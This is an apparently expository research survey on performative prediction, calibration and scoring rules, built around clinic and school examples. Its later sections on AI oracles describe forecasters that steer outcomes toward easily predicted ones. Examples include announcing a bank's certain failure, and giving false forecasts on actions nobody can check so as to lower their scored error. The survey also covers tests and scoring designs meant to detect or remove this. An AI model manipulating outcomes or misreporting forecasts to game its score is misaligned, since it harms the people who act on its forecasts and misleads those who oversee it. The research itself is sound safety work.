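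Random assignment is the most serious requirement because some patients must go without care. If the clinic had enough care for everyone but withheld it from half the patients in a trial of 71,000, about 21,000 more people would die than if it had treated them all. No clinic would continue such a trial, since the difference between 70% and 10% survival is obvious after a few dozen patients. Where the differences are small enough to make a long trial acceptable, each patient also has less to gain from it.

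Withholding care from only one patient in ten leaves fewer patients untreated at first, but each untreated patient counts ten times, so the estimates for rules that refuse care become very noisy. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback* (2018) warns of large errors when the rule under study differs a lot from the one that produced the data. To judge those rules as precisely as in the even trial, the clinic would need roughly as many untreated patients as that trial had, and about nine times as many treated ones.

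A forecaster might do better by learning during ordinary use, moving away from bad decisions as evidence against them builds up. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) leaves this online version of performative omniprediction open. The paper's online guarantee is a form of performative stability, not the optimality that an omnipredictor needs.

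## What carries over from multicalibration, and what does not

The idea of using one model for many losses comes from research on forecasts that don't affect outcomes. For example, an estimate of someone's chance of being infected with a virus today doesn't affect whether they are infected. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, point out that the same estimate may have to inform very different decisions, such as whether the person can go for a stroll or go to work in a nursing home. A 0.1 chance of infection might be low enough for a stroll but far too high for work in a nursing home. The usual approach is to train a separate model for each loss, but Gopalan and colleagues proved that a single multicalibrated predictor can serve a very wide range of losses.

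### Why one number is enough for ordinary forecasts

If decisions cannot change a yes-or-no outcome, the expected loss of each decision depends only on the probability of a yes. A user who wants a low squared error should report that probability, while one who wants a low absolute error should report 1 if the probability is at least a half and 0 otherwise.

Real forecasts are not the true probabilities. Two people with a forecast of 0.1 may have true probabilities of 0 and 0.2, and a rival decision rule that uses their features might distinguish them. Multicalibration limits how much better the rival rule can do by doing so. Suppose the rule sets how many days each person should isolate. Among people with a forecast of 0.1, calibration means that a tenth are infected. Multicalibration for the rival rule means that its decisions within this group are uncorrelated with infection, so it isolates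 infected and healthy people for the same number of days on average.

If the loss is convex, the loss from the average of two decisions is never higher than the average of their losses. Isolating everyone in the group for the average number of days would therefore do at least as well as the rival rule. So the rival rule can't beat the best single decision for the group, which is the one a user would choose from the forecast. The same argument applies to every other forecast value.

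It fails for losses that aren't convex. Suppose a quarter of patients have a low temperature, half a normal one and a quarter a high one, scored as −1, 0 and 1. Patients with a low or high temperature are ill, and the rest are healthy. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated for the score, because the average score is zero among both the ill and the healthy. Suppose also that the loss of a decision t is |t| for a healthy person and 1 − |t| for an ill one. Setting t equal to each patient's score gives a loss of 0 for everyone, while using the same t for all patients gives an expected loss of 0.5.

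Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, avoid this problem by deriving the tests from the loss. As before, let Δ(t) be the amount by which a positive outcome changes the loss of decision t. The gap between a rule's real average loss and the loss that the forecasts predict for it is then

E[Δ(h(x)) × (y − p)].

For a rival rule h, Δ(h(x)) depends only on the features, so the forecaster can test it on the whole population without sorting people by forecast. This weaker requirement is called multiaccuracy. Under the predictor's own rule, the decision depends only on p, so ordinary calibration makes the gap zero. Multiaccuracy and calibration together therefore give omniprediction, by the three-step proof that Kim and Perdomo later adapted to response models. In the temperature example, Δ(t) is 1 − 2|t| and the gap is −0.5, so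 this test detects the error that multicalibration for the score does not detect.

Using calibration and multiaccuracy instead of multicalibration also takes fewer checks. With ten forecast levels and 1,000 rival rules, multicalibration takes 10,000 checks, one for each rule at each level. Calibration takes 10 and multiaccuracy takes 1,000. Testing the rival rules themselves is enough for squared error. It is also enough for every bounded loss, convex or not, if each rule chooses between only two decisions. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends the result to outcomes with more than two classes.

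### From one number to a list

Calibration is enough for the predictor's own rules because the user's decision depends on a single number. With a response model, the decision depends on one probability for each possible decision. Suppose a model gives two patients a 0.7 chance of survival with care, but without care it gives one of them 0.1 and the other 0.65. If giving care counts as much as 0.2 of a death, the first patient should get care and the second should not. Sorting patients by their chance of survival with care would put both in the same group.

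Full calibration has to sort people by their whole list of probabilities, one for each decision. If the forecaster rounds each probability to one of ten levels, an ordinary forecast sorts people into 10 cells. A response model sorts them into 100 cells for two decisions, 100,000 for five and ten billion for ten. Kim and Perdomo reject the direct translation of multicalibration because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of decisions, even though the outcome is still yes or no.

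The amount of data needed grows just as fast. Estimating one probability to within about 0.05 takes roughly 400 people, and each cell needs that many for every decision. If people are spread evenly over the cells, a trial needs 80,000 participants for two decisions and 200 million for five. A model that uses only a few of the cells needs fewer participants, but it may be too coarse to predict accurately how the rival rules would perform.

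The usual definition of multicalibration weights each cell's error by the cell's share of the population, which only hides the problem. If 100,000 cells each hold an equal share of the population, no weighted error can be larger than 0.00001, so a completely wrong model would pass at any practical tolerance.

Ordinary omniprediction has a similar problem when the outcome isn't yes or no. In an example from *Omnipredictors*, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniform between 0.8 and 1. The best decision is the mean, 0.54, under squared error and the median, about 0.83, under absolute error, and neither can be computed from the other. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives a method for a family of losses that depend on d such statistics. Its running time grows like (1/ε)ᵈ, where ε is the error tolerance. With five statistics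 and a tolerance of 0.1, (1/ε)ᵈ is again 100,000.

Calibrating the model separately for each decision would take only 50 cells for five decisions. Suppose a hospital can offer a drug or an operation, and its patients fall into two equal groups.

| Patients | Actual survival, drug | Actual survival, operation | Model, drug | Model, operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
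| Second half | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model's forecasts for each treatment are calibrated. Half the patients have a drug forecast of 0.6 and half have 0.4, and each group would survive at its forecast rate if given the drug. All patients have an operation forecast of 0.5, and half would survive if everyone had the operation. But a user who wants to save lives would give the drug to the first group and the operation to the second, and only 40% of all patients would survive, compared with 50% if everyone got the same treatment. The operation forecast is too low for the first group and too high for the second. These errors cancel out when everyone has the operation, but not when the user chooses who has it based on the drug forecasts.

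### Two cheaper conditions

Kim and Perdomo put two weaker conditions in place of full calibration. Multiaccuracy under performativity requires that, for every rival rule h and every decision d,

|E[(r(x, d) − m(x, d)) × 1{h(x) = d}]| ≤ ε,

where 1{h(x) = d} is 1 for people to whom the rule gives d and 0 for everyone else. If a rival would operate on patients under 60, for example, the model has to be right about how many of them would survive the operation, and about how many of the others would survive the drug.

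This condition does not involve a loss function. For any loss ℓ(d, y), the error in a rule's predicted loss is the sum, over all decisions, of Δ(d) times the expression between the bars. A model that meets the condition therefore predicts the loss of every rival rule approximately correctly, for every bounded loss ℓ(d, y). This guarantee does not cover losses that also depend on the person's features, such as one that counts a child's death as worse than an adult's.

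The condition takes little compute to check. To test the rival rules, POI-Boost runs its classifier twice per loss in every round, or 200 times for 100 losses. Checking multiaccuracy takes two runs per decision, or 10 for five decisions, regardless of the number of losses.

Decision calibration applies the same test to the model's own rules. For every bounded loss ℓ(d, y) and every decision d, the model has to be right on average about the people who get d under its rule for that loss. Shengjia Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for outcomes with many classes, where full calibration also becomes impractical. The hospital's model fails this test. Its rule for saving lives is to operate on the second half of the patients, for whom it predicts 50% survival when the true figure is 20%, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

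Corollary 5.5 in Kim and Perdomo's paper states that a model which meets both conditions with tolerance ε is a performative omnipredictor for all bounded losses ℓ(d, y), with an error of at most 4ε. That bound is right for two decisions, but their argument gives 2kε for k decisions, because each decision can contribute its own error.

The larger figure can occur. Suppose there are five equal groups of people and five decisions. A rival rule assigns a different decision to each group, and the model underestimates each assigned decision's chance of success in that group by 0.05. The model's rule also assigns a different decision to each group, never the same one as the rival, and the model overestimates these chances by 0.05. Each decision then adds an error of only 0.01 to any test, but the model's rule can be 0.10 worse than the rival. A forecaster with many decisions can allow for this by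 setting a smaller tolerance.

### The cost of checking every loss

Decision calibration may take a lot of computation to check, because the model has a different rule for each loss and there are infinitely many losses. With k decisions and two possible outcomes, a loss ℓ(d, y) consists of 2k numbers, one for each pair of decision and outcome. If the forecaster tries every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each number, there are about 194,000 losses for two decisions and 17 trillion for five. Kim and Perdomo acknowledge that a search like this might take time exponential in the number of decisions.

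The search is easier with two decisions. Each loss divides the square of possible probability pairs along a straight line, with one decision on each side, so the forecaster only has to look for a line with a large error on one side. With more decisions, a rule can divide the possible lists of probabilities into more regions, which makes the search harder.

The amount of data needed grows much more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of losses. By the earlier formula for trial data, about 715,000 cases would be enough to check a fixed model with five decisions against all 17 trillion losses to within 0.05. Filling every cell would take 200 million cases, so the check needs far less data even if the computation remains slow.

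Correcting the model is easy once the search has found a loss for which the model fails. The software stores the 2k numbers that define the loss, along with the decision concerned, and shifts the probability as POI-Boost does. So a reasonably small model exists that works for every bounded loss ℓ(d, y), however complicated the response function is. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to find such a model quickly, and whether a condition that doesn't refer to losses could replace decision calibration, as multicalibration does for ordinary forecasts.

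### Why a published forecast is cheaper

Perdomo avoids the exponential growth by calibrating the published forecast instead of a response model. The forecast is a single number even if it changes the outcome, so ten levels still give ten cells. Performative multicalibration needs about as much data and running time as ordinary multicalibration. In both cases the error falls like 1/√n with n cases, and no method can improve on this in general, because the problem includes estimating how often a biased coin lands heads.

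The forecaster loses optimality, since this route leads only to performative stability. If the clinic publishes 0.1 for everyone, only one cell is occupied and its forecast is exactly right, but finding the better decision also requires knowing that the chance of survival with care is 0.7.

### Which newer results survive

Research on ordinary omniprediction has advanced quickly since 2025. The papers analyse forecasts that do not affect the outcome, so one can only infer how far their proofs extend to outcome performativity. Impossibility results should carry over, because ordinary prediction is the special case of outcome performativity in which the forecast has no effect. Methods are less likely to carry over, since they may rely on the outcome not changing in response to the forecast.

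*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* shows that, with n cases, no method can guarantee both calibration and multiaccuracy with an error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/5), even if there is only one multiaccuracy test. Omniprediction alone can be achieved with an error of about n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 100,000 cases for calibration and multiaccuracy together, and 10,000 for omniprediction. Calibration and multiaccuracy are hard to achieve together because the forecaster can verify calibration only if many people share each forecast, while multiaccuracy may require forecasts that follow the features closely. This lower bound should also hold for a fully calibrated response model. It may not apply to decision calibration, which is a weaker requirement.

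The paper's faster method probably doesn't carry over in general. It relies on every proper loss being a mixture of simple losses that depend on which side of a threshold the forecast falls, but a response model has no single number to compare with a threshold. The clinic's choice between care and no care might be an exception if every user counts deaths plus some cost of care. The best decision then depends only on whether care raises the chance of survival by more than its cost, so a version of the method that estimates this increase might work.

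For yes-or-no outcomes, K29's binary search can adapt the method of Farina and Perdomo to forecasts that change the outcome. With three or more classes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, so there is no interval to halve. A fixed-point theorem still guarantees that a suitable forecast exists if the tests are continuous, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find one, so the method's guarantee probably carries over without its speed.

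### Measures of calibration for decision-makers

Researchers have also recently studied how to measure the harm that imperfect calibration does to people who act on forecasts. Calibration decision loss is the most that any user could gain by treating some forecasts as if they had been different numbers, but nobody can estimate it reliably from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which perfectly calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each forecast appears only once in the sample, so with hindsight a user could replace every one with the outcome that followed. Under squared error, the apparent gain is at least 1/9 however large the sample is, although the true gain is zero.

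*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) restricts which replacements count. Estimation becomes possible if a higher forecast can never get a lower replacement, but it remains impossible if the only requirement is that replacements change gradually with the forecast. Bairaktari and colleagues allow every replacement but have users round forecasts before acting on them, so that many cases share the same value.

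These estimates should still work when forecasts change outcomes, as long as the cases are independent, because the proofs use only pairs of forecasts and outcomes, however the outcomes came about. But the measured loss no longer shows how much users could gain by acting differently, because the records contain only the outcomes that followed the original decisions. If the clinic publishes 0.1 for everyone, its calibration decision loss is zero, even though giving care would save 60 more patients in every 100.

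How users round can also determine whether a self-consistent forecast exists. Rounding at fixed cut-offs creates jumps like the school's, but Bairaktari and colleagues also allow random rounding, which can smooth out those jumps as varying the counsellors' thresholds did.

### Deterministic forecasts

Noarov and Roth, who removed the randomness from ordinary omniprediction, note that random forecasts are harder to audit. But fixing the random draws in advance doesn't always work. In their example, there are two equally common types of people, and the outcome never happens to the first type and always happens to the second. A predictor forecasts 1/3 for the first type two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if the forecaster fixes one of the two numbers for each type, the average calibration error is at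 least 1/6.

In their solution, the forecaster uses past outcomes to estimate each type's true probability and keeps the random forecasts near that estimate. The margin of error shrinks as a type recurs, so the forecaster learns more about types that appear often. For types that appear rarely, the forecaster can make the random draws in advance, because the errors on these types average out over the population. With enough data on the two types in the example, the forecasts approach 0 and 1.

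When forecasts change outcomes, only the method for rare types seems to carry over. If every student's record is different, a school can draw 0.499 or 0.5 once for each possible record and still pass a finite list of tests. The forecasts are then deterministic, but whether a student gets help still depends on an arbitrary draw. If many students have identical records, the school has no fixed probability to estimate, because those students graduate at a rate of 0.8 or 0.4 depending on the forecast. No single forecast matches the graduation rate it produces, so more data can't help the school find one.

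A response model doesn't have this problem. The chances of graduating with and without help are both fixed numbers, and POI-Boost already learns them without producing a random model. Noarov and Roth's method could probably make such a model multiaccurate by treating each combination of features and decision as a separate type. It wouldn't directly cover decision calibration, whose tests depend on the model's probabilities for all decisions at once. This limits how much data the method could save, because the 1/ε⁴ in POI-Boost's data requirement comes from checking the model's own rules, not the rival rules.

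## The third view: change how the forecaster is scored or what it is asked

The forecasters discussed so far made mistakes only because they lacked data. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may also have a reason to mislead, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others and the forecast helps determine which one occurs. The third view is that whoever commissions the forecast should remove this reason by changing either the scoring or the question.

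Much of this work concerns oracles. In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, which might make it safer than a system that pursues goals in the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defends one such design, Scientist AI, whose predictor learns to estimate how probable statements are. The predictor treats most of the text it learns from as evidence that someone made a claim, not as evidence that the claim is true. But *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to change what they do, so even a system that only answers questions affects the events it describes.

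### Why accuracy can favour a bad outcome

If a forecast p leads to an outcome probability r, its expected squared error is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it falls as r approaches 0 or 1. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the first term, while one who influences the outcome can reduce both.

The expected squared errors of the clinic's two self-consistent forecasts differ only in the second term, which is 0.09 for the forecast of 0.1 and 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected squared error therefore publishes 0.1, and 90% of patients die. That forecast is honest and would pass a calibration check.

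The best-scoring forecast can also be false. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. Each patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger extra care and understates the patient's risk by 20 percentage points. Its expected squared error is 0.13, while any forecast above 70% has an expected squared error of more than 0.41.

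Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster who knows the response function and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. The person who sets the scoring rule doesn't know the response function. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes the chance p of a run on a bank, and the resulting chance is

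r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast of 1 has the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, because it makes a run 94.6% likely. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the best of these, 0.1 and 0.9, each have an expected squared error of 0.09. The newspaper's AI would therefore minimize its expected error by announcing that the bank is certain to fail, even though a forecast of 0.1 would probably have saved it.

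### How far off the best-scoring forecast can be

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance before anyone publishes a forecast, and publication moves the chance a fifth of the way towards the forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.7. Publishing 0.71 raises the chance to 0.702, so the forecast is wrong by 0.008, which adds about 0.00006 to the expected squared error. But the event also becomes slightly more predictable, which subtracts about 0.0008, over ten times as much. A small exaggeration therefore improves the expected score. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.767, which raises the chance to only 0.713.

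Other strictly proper scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For each such rule, and for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast, but some other forecast scores better. In these examples, the probability of the outcome always changes by less than the forecast does, so they don't depend on an unusually influential forecaster.

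They also show that such cases are typical under certain assumptions. Suppose the response function is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, and no particular combination of value and slope has a positive probability. If the scoring rule is also smooth, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring. For a forecast to be both, a small change in it would have to leave the outcome's probability unchanged, or the scoring rule would have to give the same score whichever outcome occurred. Under squared error, the two scores are equal only when the forecast is 0.5.

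The clinic is an exception, since its best-scoring forecast of 0.1 is also self-consistent. Its response function is flat except at the threshold, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating slightly. In the theorem, flat functions have probability zero, but real institutions often use thresholds. For these institutions, a forecaster choosing the wrong side of the threshold is a greater danger than a slightly false forecast.

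When the response is smooth, Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most the slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from 0.5. With a slope of 0.2, the error is therefore never more than 0.1. In the example above, the error is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, which equals the bound.

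For other rules, the limit on the error depends on how strongly the rule rewards predictable outcomes compared with how sharply it punishes errors. Let G(p) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the outcome has probability p. The error is then at most the slope times |G′(p)/G″(p)|. If G(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small. With a slope of 0.5 and K = 50, the error is at most 0.01.

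The rule that achieves this accuracy penalizes the same small mistake about 4,000 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. They prove that every rule with comparable accuracy has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

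The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some self-consistent forecasts to others. This would help at the clinic, because e^(Kp) rises with the survival probability, so the forecaster would prefer 0.7 to 0.1. But the preference would reverse if someone applied the same rule to the probability of death, so the rule is safe only if whoever sets it knows which outcome is good.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random linear response functions and a score equivalent to squared error. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly the distance if two of the five probabilities were off by 0.07 in opposite directions. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138.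 Their general limits on the error were quite loose here, and the error depended more on where the self-consistent forecast lay than on how much influence the forecaster had. Nobody knows how closely real responses resemble random linear functions, so these figures give only a rough idea of the problem's size.

Threatening to punish dishonesty also only partly helps. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to two models of how a forecast influences the outcome, with an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecast and the original probability. In the "drift" model, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as in the example with 0.7. In the "reversion" model, an extreme forecast moves the probability towards 0.5, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain.

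Under a strictly proper scoring rule, no finite penalty makes honesty exactly optimal in either model, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. This is because a tiny lie barely changes the expected penalty but has a larger effect on predictability. In the drift example, a moderate penalty lowers the best forecast from 0.767 to 0.725, and one ten times as large lowers it to 0.704.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary whatever the outcome and keeping the audits, so that the forecaster can gain only by avoiding penalties. Chan acknowledges that this assumes the auditor can tell how far the forecast was from the true probability, and that nobody knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Honesty also means something different here than on the first view. In the reversion model, a forecaster who is honest in Chan's sense publishes an original probability of 0.8,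 even though publishing it lowers the actual chance to about 0.69.

### Would a forecaster trained on past data do this?

One objection is that developers train most predictive systems on historical records. A prediction about 2015 cannot change what happened that year, so training rewards these systems only for accuracy, not for influencing outcomes.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* develops this idea. A system trained on historical data might learn to model the world well and match its predictions to its beliefs, without learning to choose predictions for their effects. When such a system made a public forecast, it would search for one that would still be accurate after people responded to it. Which one it found would depend on where the search began. At the clinic, a search that started at 0.3 would move to 0.1 and stay there, while one that started at 0.6 would move to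 0.7. Patients' outcomes would therefore depend on an arbitrary starting point, even though nobody would be steering the clinic towards deaths.

Hudson gives several reasons why a forecaster might steer outcomes anyway. It might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. It might have learned from historical data to maximise its score, and then find new ways to do so once it can influence outcomes. Developers might use a training method that rewards influence. Competition might also select for steering, if customers keep the systems with the best track records and those records are partly due to influence.

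An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows how competition could have this effect without any intention on the system's part. An AI repeatedly predicted whether each of 201 people would choose one box or two in a game. Its accuracy rose when it always predicted two boxes, because people changed their behaviour, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one. To anyone comparing the two records, the AI that predicted two boxes would have seemed to be getting better at prediction, although neither AI had changed.

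Testing can partly answer whether a particular system steers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes telling a model that its users will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The testers would then ask again, this time telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If it predicts simpler experiments only when it expects people to follow its predictions, it is probably choosing outcomes that are easy to predict. A model that passed could still steer in situations unlike the test.

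### Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

One can also change the question to one whose answer the forecast can't affect. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke propose a counterfactual oracle. A random event occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is trained only on these cases. It therefore learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the oracle's incentive to steer outcomes because what happens after people read an answer doesn't affect its reward.

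Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast company profits. If investors saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would have made 6 with no forecast. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which would be correct if nobody saw it, but the profit after publication is 7.8. A self-consistent forecast would be 10.5.

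Whether that answer is useful depends on what people do with it. If nobody at the school would help a student without a forecast, the oracle predicts a 0.4 chance of graduating. The staff then help the student, and the chance rises to 0.8. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general, since people who ask for warnings usually want to prevent what the warnings describe. At the clinic, however, if the staff would treat half the patients when they had no forecast, the oracle would predict a 0.4 chance of survival. The staff would withhold care because of that forecast, and the chance would fall to 0.1.

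The design also requires real cases in which people act without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by confining the erasures to the model the oracle uses for planning. No patient then has to go without a forecast, but the oracle's answers depend on how well that model describes a world without the forecast.

### Forecasts conditional on what people do

Asking what would happen under each possible response is more informative. Boeken and colleagues call the answer a conditional forecast. For the school, this forecast is the same pair of numbers as the correct response model, 0.8 with help and 0.4 without.

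They also show that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition (here, whether the student gets help) and nothing unrecorded affects both the condition and the outcome. The chance of graduating with help is then the same whatever the forecaster says, a property they call forecast-invariance. When we know only which variables can affect which others, these requirements are also necessary. If the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, no correct conditional forecast exists for some response functions.

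A forecast can affect the outcome in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the school records only whether a student got help, but counsellors give long sessions to students whose forecast chance of graduating with help is below 0.8 and short sessions to the rest. Students graduate at a rate of 0.9 after long sessions and 0.7 after short ones. Every forecast below 0.8 is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so the original problem returns for the students who get help.

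The natural reply is to ask about long and short sessions separately. Hudson raises the same difficulty with a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not meals, and shows that asking about increasingly specific options need not take long. With two options at a time, about 20 comparisons are enough to choose among a million. If the forecaster can also predict which option the user will eventually choose, one comparison between that option and all the others is enough.

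This works for choices that the staff can list, but not for a patient who overhears a poor forecast and loses hope, because nobody chooses or records that response. Boeken and colleagues warn that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

### Which conditional forecasts anyone can check

Once the staff have acted, we can check a conditional forecast only for the action they took. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of occurring after publication, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that have none. If the clinic always gives care, anyone can check the 0.7 forecast with care, but the forecast without care could be any lower number.

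A forecaster can exploit this. Suppose clinic staff choose the action with the higher forecast survival, and the forecaster wants a low squared error on the action taken. An honest forecast leads to care and an expected error of 0.21. If the forecaster instead claims that survival is 0.05 with care and 0.1 without it, the staff withhold care and the expected error is 0.09. The forecast of 0.1 is correct, and nobody can check the 0.05 because no patient receives care. In the earlier example, a model with these numbers led the clinic to withhold care by mistake, but here the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting them.

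If one forecaster advises a user who always takes the best-looking action, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the user gets the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which are good. Hudson traces this general result to a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

With other ways of choosing actions, even the part of the forecast that people can check may be false. Boeken and colleagues give an example where the true probability of an event is 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. The user takes B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. An honest forecaster gets action A and an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.4 for both gets action B and a lower expected error of 0.21, although both numbers are wrong. If the user picks an action at random a third of the time, lying still has a lower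 expected error than honesty, about 0.22 compared with 0.24. They use examples like this to prove that no ordinary scoring rule works for every way of choosing actions, even when the forecast affects only the choice.

### Scoring rules that do work

One solution is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the user. If the clinic pays 1 for each survivor, the forecaster wants the staff to give care. But getting them to do so only requires the forecast with care to be higher than the forecast without it, so forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 would earn as much as 0.7 and 0.1.

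Boeken and colleagues therefore add a smaller reward for accuracy. The clinic might give the forecaster 1 point if the patient survives, plus 0.5 × (1 − squared error). An honest forecast then scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 1.095 on average, while the lie that prevents care scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.555. This works because the accuracy reward is never more than 0.5, and care raises the chance of survival by 0.6. The clinic would have to know in advance that the chances of survival under its options differed by at least 0.5.

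It would also have to put its goals into numbers. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that an outcome might change what the user wants or whether the user can report it honestly. The objection is particularly serious for oracles, which are meant to avoid giving an AI goals about outcomes, because an oracle rewarded for good outcomes has a reason to bring them about, or to bring about reports that they occurred.

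Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to score only the error, (p − r)², and leave out the unpredictability term. The clinic doesn't know r, but it can estimate the error from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If a share s of n patients survive after a forecast of f, the estimate is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second part corrects for chance variation in s. If six of ten patients survive after a forecast of 0.7, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the average is zero if the forecast is correct. This score doesn't reward the forecaster for causing outcomes that are easy to predict, and two patients per action are enough to make the incentive right on average.

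This score makes the forecaster indifferent between outcomes, but it doesn't reward the forecaster for being helpful. The lie that the chance of survival is 0.05 with care and 0.1 without it now scores the same as the truth, instead of higher. The score also requires repeated outcomes under the same forecast, so we can't use it to evaluate the forecast of a single bank run.

Testing every action does penalize lying. Suppose the clinic follows the better-looking forecast 90% of the time and takes the other action 10% of the time. It divides each squared error by the probability of the action taken, as Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 for such decisions. The expected score is then the sum of the expected squared errors for both actions, whichever one looks better. Honest forecasts give 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, while claiming 0.05 with care gives about 0.72. But the clinic has to withhold care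 from one patient in ten, so about six more patients in every 100 die. It also has to know the probability of taking each action.

Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast can be learned in a single step if every action has some chance of occurring and forecast-invariance holds. Fitting it to data gathered under any earlier forecast gives the correct numbers, provided there is enough data and the model can represent them. Retraining then changes nothing, so the forecast is performatively stable. If the loss is the error alone, the forecast is also performatively optimal, because its error is zero. Stability and optimality no longer conflict because this loss does not reward making outcomes predictable.

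### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's proposal removes the unpredictability term, r(1 − r), without needing repeated outcomes or a statement of the user's goals. Two forecasters give conditional forecasts, the user acts, and each forecaster's score is the other's squared error minus their own. Both face the same outcome, so r(1 − r) cancels in the subtraction, leaving the square of the rival's mistake minus the square of one's own. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because that helps both equally.

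The user also needs a suitable rule for choosing an action. In the main version, the user keeps the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, then takes the action with the best remaining forecast. Suppose both forecasters know the clinic's true probabilities and the second reports them honestly.

| First forecaster's report | Action | First forecaster's expected error | Second forecaster's expected error | First forecaster's score |
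|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | care | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Claims 0.05 with care | care | 0.63 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| Claims 0.95 without care | no care | 0.81 | 0.09 | −0.72 |

A forecaster who understates the value of care can't stop the staff from giving it, because they still act on the rival's honest forecast of 0.7. Overstating survival without care does change the staff's decision, but the outcome then shows that the forecast was false. If both forecasters put survival with care at 0.05, each would score zero, and either could gain 0.42 by switching to the honest forecast.

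Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster could gain by changing only their own report, the user takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Both forecasters are honest about that action. Averaging the two forecasts also works if the user's preferences meet a standard condition, which expected-utility preferences do.

Averaging forecasts can fail with three forecasters. Suppose the survival rate is 0.9 with one treatment and 0.8 with another, and all three forecasters claim 0 for the better treatment and 0.8 for the worse one. Even if one of them switches to claiming 1 for the better treatment and 0 for the worse, the averages are 0.33 for the better and 0.53 for the worse. The staff therefore choose the worse treatment, and the false claim about the better one is never tested. Two forecasters acting together could correct this, but there is little reason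 to use three at all.

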